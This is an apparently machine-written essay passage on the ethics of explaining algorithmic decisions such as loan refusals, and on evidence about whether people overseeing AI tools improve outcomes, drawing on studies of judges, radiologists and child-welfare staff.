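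Lazar thinks institutions must be able to explain their decisions on request, well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether they are using their power properly. He regards this duty as complementary to Vredenburgh's individual right. The applicant could waive her own right to an explanation, but she couldn't release the lender from a duty to the public.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk agrees that governments must explain their algorithms, but warns that common forms of explanation can give officials and experts more power. Suppose a child-protection system tells parents that they can get their child back if they move house and stop drinking. The parents now know what to do, but they have to rearrange their lives on the instructions of a system whose reasons they can't examine. Publishing technical details doesn't solve the problem, because most people would need experts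 to interpret them, and those experts often work for the companies that build the systems. Vredenburgh's free experts would therefore have to be independent of the institutions they explain.

Pamuk wants officials to defend the whole system, including what it tries to predict or achieve, how well it does so, and who gains and loses from it. In 2025 the US State Department began using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups, and revoked the visas of those it identified. Students could learn what not to write from a list of suspicious phrases, but under Pamuk's proposal the government would have to defend searching their posts at all.

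Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, focus instead on how the decision-maker treats the person being judged. They argue that decision-makers owe people a certain kind of consideration, and that using an automated system sometimes violates this duty. They count this as a weighty reason against using opaque systems. On this view, an explanation could show the applicant that the lender had considered her properly, but couldn't make up for a failure to do so.

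### What the lender would have to write

Suppose the lender refuses the applicant mainly because her oldest account is only a year old. If it followed Vredenburgh's account, it might write:

> We refuse applicants whose estimated chance of default is above 10 percent. A short credit history raises the estimate, because it gives us little evidence of how someone handles debt. People who build up some savings before borrowing tend to keep up better with their payments. An independent adviser can go through your file with you for free.

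This letter gives the rule, a reason for it, some causal advice and a way to challenge the decision. It could go to every refused applicant with a short history. A letter that satisfied Kim and Routledge would be more personal:

> The main reason for our decision was the age of your oldest account, which a credit bureau reported as one year. If that age is wrong, our head of lending will correct it and reconsider your application. We have also used your application to retrain our model. You can withdraw your permission for further uses of your data.

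Here the facts and the lender's conduct matter most, and the letter doesn't defend the rule. Lazar's standard calls for a public report, which needn't mention the applicant at all:

> The board chose the 10 percent limit in March, under the powers in our lending licence. We trained the model on loans made between 2018 and 2023 and did not use browsing history. Small changes to an applicant's recorded income reversed 4 percent of decisions. We publish refusal rates for men and women with similar finances.

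Lazar asks for the rules, the evidence and the people responsible, and for signs that the system treats similar cases alike and doesn't change its decisions for trivial reasons. He gives browsing history as an example of data that plausibly shouldn't affect a person's creditworthiness. Pamuk writes about governments, so her standard would apply most directly to a state-backed loan scheme. The minister responsible would have to explain why the scheme should minimise defaults rather than, say, help newcomers start businesses, and say which groups it refuses most often.

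Each text is better at exposing some faults than others.

| Fault | Letter about the rule | Letter about her file | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The bureau reported the wrong date** | Only if the adviser checks it | Yes | No |
| **The rule is unfair to recent immigrants, who have short histories** | Yes, if she questions the reason given | Partly, because it names the input | Yes, if the report covers them |
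| **The model refuses women more often than men with similar finances** | Only if the adviser sees enough cases | No | Yes |

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor 2023) gives a reason for these differences. An explanation that helps someone pursue her own goals may not show whether she was treated fairly, because that depends on how the lender treats other people. If the lender tells the applicant that she needed an income of $40,000, she can't tell whether it required only $35,000 of someone else. Taylor thinks people should generally have access to explanations that together serve every purpose, though no single explanation has to. She doubts that automated systems can supply them.

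If the lender could send only one document, the letter about the applicant's file would probably be the most useful to her, because she is best placed to spot a wrong date. It would be a poor choice for the public, because nobody could work out from thousands of private letters whether the lender treated women fairly unless someone collected them.

### How far the right reaches

An approval can hide unfair treatment. Jamie Hansson got her card but complained about the terms. Vredenburgh doesn't discuss favourable decisions separately, but her reasons also apply to approved borrowers who want to influence the rules or suspect they are paying too much. For Kim and Routledge, a borrower doesn't have to suspect anything, since anyone whose data the company uses can ask for an update. This includes people whose data only helped to train a model, though their explanation can be less specific. On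 Lazar's view, the public also has an interest in approvals, because a lender that is too generous to some applicants isn't treating like cases alike.

All three arguments can apply to private firms, under different conditions. Vredenburgh's right applies to firms that people can't realistically avoid and whose decisions have serious consequences. She adds that personal explanations matter less if lenders use a variety of scoring models, since no single set of criteria then decides whether someone can borrow. Kim and Routledge's argument applies to firms that rely on people's consent to process their data. Lazar's strictest requirements apply to firms that govern, such as online platforms, which he says have in effect rewritten copyright law by removing more material than the law requires. One lender among dozens hardly governs anyone, but a company whose scores most lenders use has a kind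 of power that no single loan officer had.

Vredenburgh's argument also covers decisions in which a human uses the system as advice, because it doesn't depend on algorithms. Its example, *The Trial*, contains none. Kim and Routledge concentrate on decisions with little or no human involvement, but an applicant who has let a lender process her data has the same reason to want an account of how it was used if a loan officer makes the final decision. Lazar requires explanations to show what each person contributed, so that nobody can avoid responsibility by blaming the computer.

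Neither Vredenburgh nor Lazar generally requires the officer to reveal his private motives, but the applicant does need to know whether the officer followed the published rule. If officers overrule the model on one application in five, a letter that describes only the model will explain those decisions incorrectly. The lender would also have to say when its officers may depart from the score, and record their reasons when they do.

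## The case that proof of reliability matters more than explanation

Critics of the right to explanation think institutions should put their effort into testing their models. A lender could send every refused applicant a clear, truthful explanation and still use a model that turns away far more good borrowers than it needs to. Another lender might give no explanations but test its model every month and correct the faults it finds, and the critics think this lender treats its applicants better.

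### Superfluous, impossible or second best

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no such right. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right to an explanation of a whole automated system, and a right grounded in public reason, the idea that institutions must justify their power in terms all citizens could accept. They argue that each right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way than some alternative to secure the good it is meant to secure.

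All of these failures could occur with the refused loan. If a credit bureau has recorded the wrong date for the applicant's oldest account, she can find the mistake by reading her record, so she doesn't need an explanation if she has a right to see and correct that record. If the model combines thousands of inputs in ways nobody can follow, the lender can't state its real reasons, even if the law requires it to. And if the model treats women unfairly, an audit is a better way to find out than a private letter to one applicant.

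Karlan and Kugelberg also object to singling out automated decisions, since governments base many policies on social and natural science without facing the same demand for justification. For example, a central bank that raises interest rates based on an economic model makes some families' mortgages unaffordable, and it doesn't write to each of them to explain why. But the central bank sets one rate for everyone, while the lender uses its model to single out one applicant and may have chosen the wrong one.

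Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to justify a right to one. Rarity alone isn't enough to rule out a right. Even if most defendants are guilty, all of them are entitled to a trial, because nobody can pick out the innocent ones in advance. Karlan and Kugelberg also have to argue that explanations catch too few mistakes to justify the burdens they impose.

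### When checkable reasons make decisions worse

Requiring explanations may make decisions less accurate. Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) start from Vredenburgh's premise that people need explanations to stand up for their own interests. To serve that purpose, an explanation has to be reliable, meaning it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning someone else can check it. Cordasco and Véliz argue that these demands conflict with accuracy in "open-ended" decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover what matters instead of applying criteria fixed beforehand.

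A speeding fine applies a fixed rule. If the limit is 30 and the camera recorded 41, the driver can dispute either number. A publisher's choice among first novels is open-ended because there is no such rule. An editor may recognise a good book without being able to say reliably what makes it good. If her employer required reasons that a rejected author could verify, she might start to favour things anyone can check, such as prizes, and choose worse books. Cordasco and Véliz think AI systems face a structurally similar trade-off between giving verifiable reasons and making good decisions.

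Credit falls in between, because the lender chooses how much risk to accept but has to discover which facts predict default. Suppose its full model is correct for 85 percent of applicants, while a scorecard that applicants could check line by line is correct for 82 percent. Over 400 applications, the model would make 60 mistakes and the scorecard 72.

Decisions about welfare benefits are often closer to the speeding fine because the law states who qualifies, so the argument does little to weaken the right to an explanation in those cases. Cordasco and Véliz also accept that institutions sometimes owe full explanations for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. They deny only that the interest in self-advocacy can support a general right by itself.

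Researchers dispute how much accuracy an institution would lose by using an interpretable model. *Putting explainable AI in context* reports the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's claim that an interpretable model could in principle replace any opaque one. If she is right, the lender could avoid the 12 extra mistakes by building a better scorecard. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, think the interpretable model will sometimes be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere. They want institutions to choose openly between accuracy and interpretability. They call adding a post-hoc explanation to an opaque model "fool's gold", because the explanation may not give the actual reasons for the decision.

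Robbins goes further and argues that requiring explanations would make machine learning redundant, because an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. A lender that knew this could write those considerations into an ordinary program and wouldn't need a model that learns from data. The argument seems too strong, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. A recruiter who learned that a model marked down graduates of women's colleges would know something was wrong.

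### The argument from medicine

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They relied on experience and, later, on trials. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medical AI should meet the same standard, which makes careful testing more important than explanation.

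London adds that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and only clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed cancer and died more often than the control group. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". A hospital that rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic systems because doctors can't follow its workings will miss illnesses it could have caught.

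A well-known example seems to count against London's argument. A neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die rated people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true of the patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put people with asthma in danger. London replies that the network was right about the risk of death under standard treatment, and that the mistake would be to use it for a decision nobody had tested it for.

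He is right about the mistake, but the example also shows a weakness in testing. Checking the network against past records would have confirmed that people with asthma were at low risk. A trial in which it decided who went to intensive care could have exposed the problem, but only by endangering patients. Doctors who could read the model might have noticed the pattern before anyone was hurt.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, use a theory they call "computational reliabilism" to explain why testing can be enough for belief. On this theory, a doctor is justified in trusting a system's results if the system is reliable, whether or not anyone can follow how it works. *From understanding to justifying* applies the theory to forensic evidence. Its evidence for reliability includes accuracy figures as well as the methods and standards that people follow in designing,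 using and maintaining a system. Durán and Jongsma doubt that a second program meant to explain an opaque system adds much, because the doctor would then need a reason to trust the second program.

But they don't think reliability is enough to act on. A doctor with a trustworthy diagnosis still has to work out what would be good for this patient. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this compelling but warn that questions of fact and value are not always easy to separate in medicine. Suppose a system ranks cancer treatments by how long patients survive. The ranking looks like a prediction, but a doctor who follows it puts survival ahead of comfort, when her patient might prefer comfort.

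The comparison with medicine is weaker for loans. In a drug trial, researchers see outcomes for both treated and untreated patients, while a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A patient can refuse a drug or stop taking it, and her doctor wants it to work for her. The loan applicant didn't choose the model, and the lender can profit from it even if it is wrong about her.

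### Whether people meet the same standard

English juries convict people without giving reasons, and the law generally forbids jurors to reveal their discussions. Requiring algorithms to explain their decisions may therefore hold them to a higher standard than the one applied to people.

John Zerilli and his colleagues made this charge of a double standard in 2019. They reviewed evidence that human decisions are often far from transparent, and argued that some proposals for explainable AI set a higher bar than is necessary or helpful. People justify their decisions to one another by citing beliefs and aims. A loan officer might say he refused a loan because he thought the applicant couldn't afford it, and nobody would expect him to describe what happened in his brain. Zerilli and his colleagues think explanations of algorithms should be of the same practical kind and needn't describe a model's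 inner workings.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply that algorithms, including those used in automated transport, should sometimes meet a higher standard than people. Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard on an empty road because its software classifies a shadow as a pedestrian. If a human driver had done this, "I thought it was a person" would be a good enough explanation. But the car's makers need to know which part of the design caused the mistake, because every car with the same software may repeat it.

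A prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants he handles, but a fault in a model that most lenders use could shut someone out of credit altogether. An officer can also answer follow-up questions, and giving a reason makes it harder for him to ignore that reason in the next case. These differences justify asking more of models, but they don't show that officers' reasons are true, so a lender that went back to human judgement might only get more believable explanations.

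### Explanations that only look like a remedy

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue in *The Case Against Explainability* that the legal demand for explanations of AI owes a lot to the importance of reason-giving in law. They see a persistent gap between what a meaningful right to an explanation would require and what machine learning can provide.

In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) think developers could provide meaningful information about algorithms more easily than most people suppose, but that doing so would worsen the "transparency fallacy", the illusion that having information amounts to having a remedy. They argue that individual rights in privacy law have placed an unreasonable burden on the average person. A refused applicant with a right to an explanation would still have to ask for it, understand it, find the fault and pursue a complaint,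 probably alone.

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) makes a similar complaint about credit scoring. He calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because a bank can formally comply with the law without giving its customers anything they can use. A bank might tell a man of 55 that his age contributed 40 percent towards his rejection. He can't become younger, and he still wouldn't know why his age should matter. Górski cites studies, some of them his own, in which lawyers struggled to understand the output of common explanation methods. Those studies used legal material, not loan refusals, so they are indirect evidence about bank customers.

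Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions instead. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how people reach a conclusion and how they defend it. Intuition or bias may influence a judge, but her written judgment has to connect the facts to the law. A Polish court that relies on an expert's opinion can't simply write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score shouldn't simply cite the score. He thinks it should set out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and argue from them to the refusal.

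This defends one refusal, whereas the justification that Huang and Grote discuss defends using the system at all. Górski wants a broad reading of the existing right to explanation, so that a technical explanation alone doesn't satisfy it.

The danger is that lenders will write persuasive letters that have little to do with why their models refused people. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to support them, which would make persuasive letters very easy to produce. His proposal would be safer if lenders were bound by the reasons they gave. If the letter says that the applicant's debts are too high for her income, and she proves that they aren't, the lender should have to approve the loan rather than look for another reason to refuse it. The letter would then help applicants contest refusals even if it didn't describe how the model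 worked.

### What would replace individual explanations

London would restrict each medical system to the tasks it has been tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test the system on several datasets that reflect different kinds of patients, then run trials comparing it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals would keep auditing it, because patients and treatments change. Edwards and Veale would keep individual rights but give more attention to impact assessments, judicial review, model repositories, and agencies that act for users.

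*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) ends by asking whether there should be a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. A credit model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often borrowers default. For example, if it gives 1,000 borrowers a 10 percent chance of default, about 100 of them should default.

A lender could test its refusals by approving a few of them at random. Suppose the model would refuse 2,000 people a year, and the lender approves 200 of them this way. If 140 repay, the lender can estimate that about 70 percent of the people the model refuses would have repaid, give or take 6 percentage points. A working model can produce this result if its cut-off is strict, because a strict cut-off turns away many people who would have repaid. Outsiders could still use the figure to judge whether the lender is too cautious, and an independent reviewer could use larger samples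 to compare men with women or one year with the next. The lender would make 60 bad loans in the test, and some of those 60 borrowers would be worse off for having defaulted.

### Who checks the checkers

With these measures, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the lender. An auditor whom the lender chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Critics raised this problem with credit-rating agencies after the 2008 financial crisis, because the firms that issued mortgage securities had paid for the ratings.

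Auditors may also need explanations. If an auditor finds that refusals have doubled in one district, she has to know why before she can tell the lender what to fix. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, points out that the debate has focused mainly on explanations for the people a system judges. She argues that opaque systems also cause problems for the people who design and apply the rules. Complaints can show auditors where to look, as subpostmasters' complaints about Horizon could have done. People can make more useful complaints if they know something about how the decision was reached.

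An audit does little for most of the people whom the lender has wrongly refused. Suppose an auditor checks 500 of 2,000 refusals and finds that 10 of them rested on false data. The lender can reconsider those 10. It can also estimate that about 30 of the 1,500 unchecked refusals have the same problem, but it doesn't know which ones.

Karlan and Kugelberg could reply with Huang and Grote's remedy of showing all 2,000 people their records. This would probably catch many of the remaining errors, and it would be cheaper than explaining every refusal. But it wouldn't help an applicant whose record is accurate but misleading, such as one who missed two payments because her bank's computers failed. She did miss the payments, so she has nothing to correct. Unless the lender tells her that they led to the refusal, she may not think to send in her bank's letter of apology.

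Defenders of a right to explanation can accept most of the proposed tests and still insist on explanations for people like the loan applicant. Lazar's public report already includes evidence of how a system performs, so he could welcome audits while still asking who authorised the rules. For Grant and colleagues, a low error rate wouldn't show that the lender had given her proper consideration.

The lender could reduce the cost by explaining refusals only to applicants who ask. If 100 of the 2,000 asked, it would write only 100 explanations. But the applicant with the apology from her bank might not ask, since she has no way of knowing that the letter matters.

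## Whether keeping a human in the decision improves it

Most institutions that use AI for serious decisions leave the final decision to a person. They expect the person and the system to catch each other's mistakes. Whether this works depends partly on what one compares the pair with. If a loan officer decides better with the model's score than without it, researchers call the improvement augmentation. If the officer and the model together also do better than the model alone, they call it synergy.

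A lender can easily have augmentation without synergy. Suppose a loan officer judges 75 percent of applicants correctly on his own, the model judges 85 percent correctly, and the officer judges 80 percent correctly when he can see the model's score. The score improves his decisions, but the lender would make fewer mistakes by using the model alone.

### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.53, from 1,955 comparisons). But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35, from 171 comparisons).

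The letter *g* stands for Hedges' *g*, which puts results from different tests on one scale:

*g* = *J* × (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary within the groups. *J* corrects for small samples and is about 0.98 with 20 people in each group. If unaided people average 70 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.53 means people with AI average about 75. With the same standard deviation, a *g* of −0.35 means a person and an AI working together score about 3.5 points below whichever of them does better alone.

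AI agents did most of the work for the review. They started from 1,759 papers, followed citations to about 15,500, kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and kept 420 of those after reading the full texts. They then extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and her colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check because the checks were small and not independent. An agent built on another company's model also checked random samples. It agreed with 90 percent of the decisions about abstracts and 83 percent of those about full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked.

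Results also varied widely around these averages. The finding about synergy comes from only 54 experiments, and the effect shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains from adding AI, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The comparison with "the better of the two" is also slightly biased against the pair. When a person and an AI are about equally good, the higher of their two scores is partly due to luck, and the pair is measured against that score.

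For a lender, the review's biggest limitation is that it excluded simple predictive models, which include many credit scores. An earlier review by the same researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is closer to the officer's situation because it covered mostly traditional AI. It analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The results were similar (*g* = 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy), although the two reviews share almost no studies. Human-AI pairs did worst at decisions, where people choose from fixed options (−0.27). They did better at creating things such as text and images, but that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

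In the 2024 review, the performance of a human paired with an AI depended most on which was better alone. The pair outperformed both when the human was better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the AI's accuracy, the interface and the participant pool the same across different tasks.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
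|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Classifying pictures of birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People judging pictures of birds corrected 17 more of the AI's mistakes per 100 pictures than they introduced, while people judging hotel reviews introduced four more than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own judgement. If so, human oversight works best where the AI is worse at the task than the people overseeing it, and an institution that buys a system because it outperforms its staff should expect decisions to get worse when those staff can overrule it.

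The 2026 review is consistent with this. It reports that AI improves people's performance more when the AI is better at the task than they are, but people can improve a great deal with the AI's help and still perform worse than the AI would alone.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

Laboratory participants may care little about hotel reviews, so studies of professionals making real decisions are also useful. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges in a large American city, using cases from October 2016 to March 2020, according to the NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and for the risk of a new arrest, then recommended release or detention. The judges overruled about 12 percent of its recommendations to release and more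 than half of its recommendations to detain.

A judge might overrule the algorithm just because she is more lenient, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved if released. Some of those 80 were in jail, so the researchers couldn't observe how they would have behaved, which is the selective labels problem that Kleinberg and colleagues faced. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could measure how misconduct among low-scoring defendants varied with judges' leniency and extrapolate to a judge who released all of them.

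Overruling the algorithm raised the rate of missed hearings or arrests among people released by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent were no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to overrule.

The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as the other judges did and for defendants with similar records, so Angelova and colleagues think they did better because of how they used facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that arrest was almost no help in predicting what the next defendant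 would do.

These judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The study therefore can't show what a judge might learn by questioning a defendant properly. A court would also probably struggle to pick out the good judges in advance. They were similar to the others in experience, politics and demographics, and differed only in being less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

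Some decisions to overrule an algorithm look like errors but reflect a different goal. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examined sentencing in Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail. The guidelines recommended an alternative to jail for offenders who scored below a cut-off. Those just below it were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The scores therefore influenced judges, but judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people recommended for one.

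Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for scoring with others who were not, before and after the change. People with low scores received less jail and prison time and people with high scores received more, but the total stayed the same, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

One reason is that judges kept giving young offenders lighter sentences. Youth is among the best predictors of reoffending, so the algorithm scored young people as high-risk, but courts have long treated them as less to blame. After courts began using the scores, young offenders' chance of jail or prison rose by four percentage points relative to that of older offenders. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points. According to the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), strict adherence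 would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether the judges improved on the algorithm depends, then, on whether young offenders should get lighter sentences. The judges' discretion was less defensible when they treated white defendants with high scores more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities also grew in the courts that relied most on the scores.

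### Doctors with AI

Radiologists make good subjects because researchers can show the same scan to many of them, with and without AI. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, since most of the conditions they were looking for have no definitive test.

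The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their own estimates moved about 18 percent closer to the AI's. The AI improved their readings when it was confident that a condition was absent and worsened them when it was unsure, and these effects cancelled out. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' accuracy by 4 percent. They therefore had something to add, and Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a perfect combination of their readings with the AI's would have been more accurate than the AI alone.

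The AI in that experiment dates from 2019 and only estimates probabilities. A doctor can question a language model and ask for its reasons, which might make it easier to use well. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 American doctors who worked through written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76 percent, against 74 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

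That result is dated, since the model is several generations old and few of the doctors had much practice with it. Many of the same researchers got a better result in 2025, in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. They asked 92 doctors what to do for a patient, such as whether to stop a drug before an operation, rather than what the patient had. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it but took about two minutes longer per case. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. This augmentation without clear synergy is broadly in line with the averages in the two reviews.

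Written cases favour the AI in these comparisons because somebody has already examined the patient, decided which facts matter and typed them up. That work is a large part of a doctor's job in a clinic, and a language model without a doctor or nurse would have to get the facts from the patient.

### Why pairs fall short

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the radiologists' results partly to double-counting. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as an independent second opinion, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

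Suppose 10 percent of patients like this one have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a faint patch on the X-ray, reads in the notes that it is an old scar, and puts the chance of pneumonia at 5 percent. An AI given the X-ray but not the notes estimates 40 percent. Going from 10 to 40 percent multiplies the odds by six (from 1:9 to 2:3). If the radiologist treats this as new evidence and multiplies her own odds by six, she goes from 1:19 to 6:19, or 24 percent. But the AI's estimate is higher only because of the patch, which she has already explained, so she should stay close to 5 percent.

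The radiologists also gave the AI's estimates too little weight compared with their own reading. In the researchers' model, this mistake alone could not have made them perform worse than they did without AI, because giving good advice too little weight is still better than ignoring it. Double-counting can make them perform worse, and it explains why the AI's estimates did harm when the radiologist was confident and the estimate was uncertain.

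Most of the bail judges had information that the algorithm lacked but couldn't tell which of it was useful, so they overruled the algorithm in the wrong cases. For yes/no verdicts, overruling the algorithm improves accuracy only if more than half of the overruled verdicts are wrong. Judges who overrule it just because a fact caught their attention seldom meet that standard.

The best-known failure is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when available evidence shows it to be wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a pilot stops scanning the instruments. In an error of commission, a person acts on a false alarm, as when a doctor orders an invasive test that the patient's notes show to be unnecessary. Automation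 bias is more likely under time pressure or when tasks are complicated, and less likely when people have to answer to others.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, they planted mistakes in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, against 85 percent for the doctors with sound advice. All 44 doctors had taken a course on using AI that covered checking its output. The experiment shows that bad advice worsens the judgement even of people trained to look for it, although the doctors met far more errors than a good system would make.

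Automation bias doesn't explain every disappointing result. Agarwal and colleagues, who define it as giving a machine's information too much weight relative to one's own, found that radiologists on average gave the machine's information too little weight. People seem able to trust a system too much in one case and too little in the next, so telling staff to trust AI more, or to trust it less, is unlikely to solve the problem.

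People may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, an economist, studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient bail 30 to 40 percent more common. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even when the algorithm's predictions did not change. Albright suggests that judges found leniency less risky when they could share the blame for a mistake. Conversely, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. An officer has a similar reason to follow a model if he expects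 trouble only when he overrules it and turns out to be wrong.

### Where human involvement helped

A fault in a Pennsylvania county's risk-scoring system let De-Arteaga and colleagues study whether professionals notice bad scores. Since August 2016, staff on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report of neglect or abuse. For the highest-risk cases, they need a supervisor's permission not to investigate. The county later discovered that the system had been miscalculating some inputs, often recording a zero where a family had a history. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

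The researchers recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores the staff had seen. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher than the displayed one, but only about 30 percent of the rest. Staff couldn't see the correct scores, so they must have responded to something else in the call or the records. The investigations suggest they were right to, since social workers went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases in that range whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated cases.

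Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. The system marked some cases for investigation unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Staff investigated 57 percent of the cases it marked this way by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all cases with that mark. They probably investigated some of these families because of a computer error.

This is good evidence that people can protect against a system with faulty data, but not that they improve on one that works, because the study didn't compare the staff's decisions with the results of following correct scores. The staff also had an advantage that many loan officers lack, because they heard the call themselves and could open the records that the system had misread. They could see a false zero as easily as an officer who reads the file can see the letter about the debt. An officer who sees only a score would have no way to notice such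 an error.

Dividing the work between people and AI may help more than having both judge every case. In the 2026 review, pairs came closer to synergy, or achieved more of it, when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers warn that this is only an association. Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for X-rays. They calculate that it would be best to send most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist who can't see its estimate, until radiologists learn to combine the AI's estimates with their own.

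The MASAI trial in Sweden, which Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025, tested radiologists working with AI in breast screening. About 106,000 women had either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening in which an AI first sorted the mammograms by risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read the riskiest, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and the radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do in the AI group.

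Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, many of which a better check would have caught. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, enough to show that the new arrangement was no worse. Unlike the studies of written cases, this trial tracked what happened to real patients. It shows that AI helped the radiologists, but because no group had the AI alone, it doesn't show whether the radiologists were still needed for every image they read.

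### Loss of skill

The hotline staff had learned to judge reports before the county introduced its score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. Even experienced staff might get worse at judging reports if they come to rely on the system, and an institution would then lose the protection they are there to provide.

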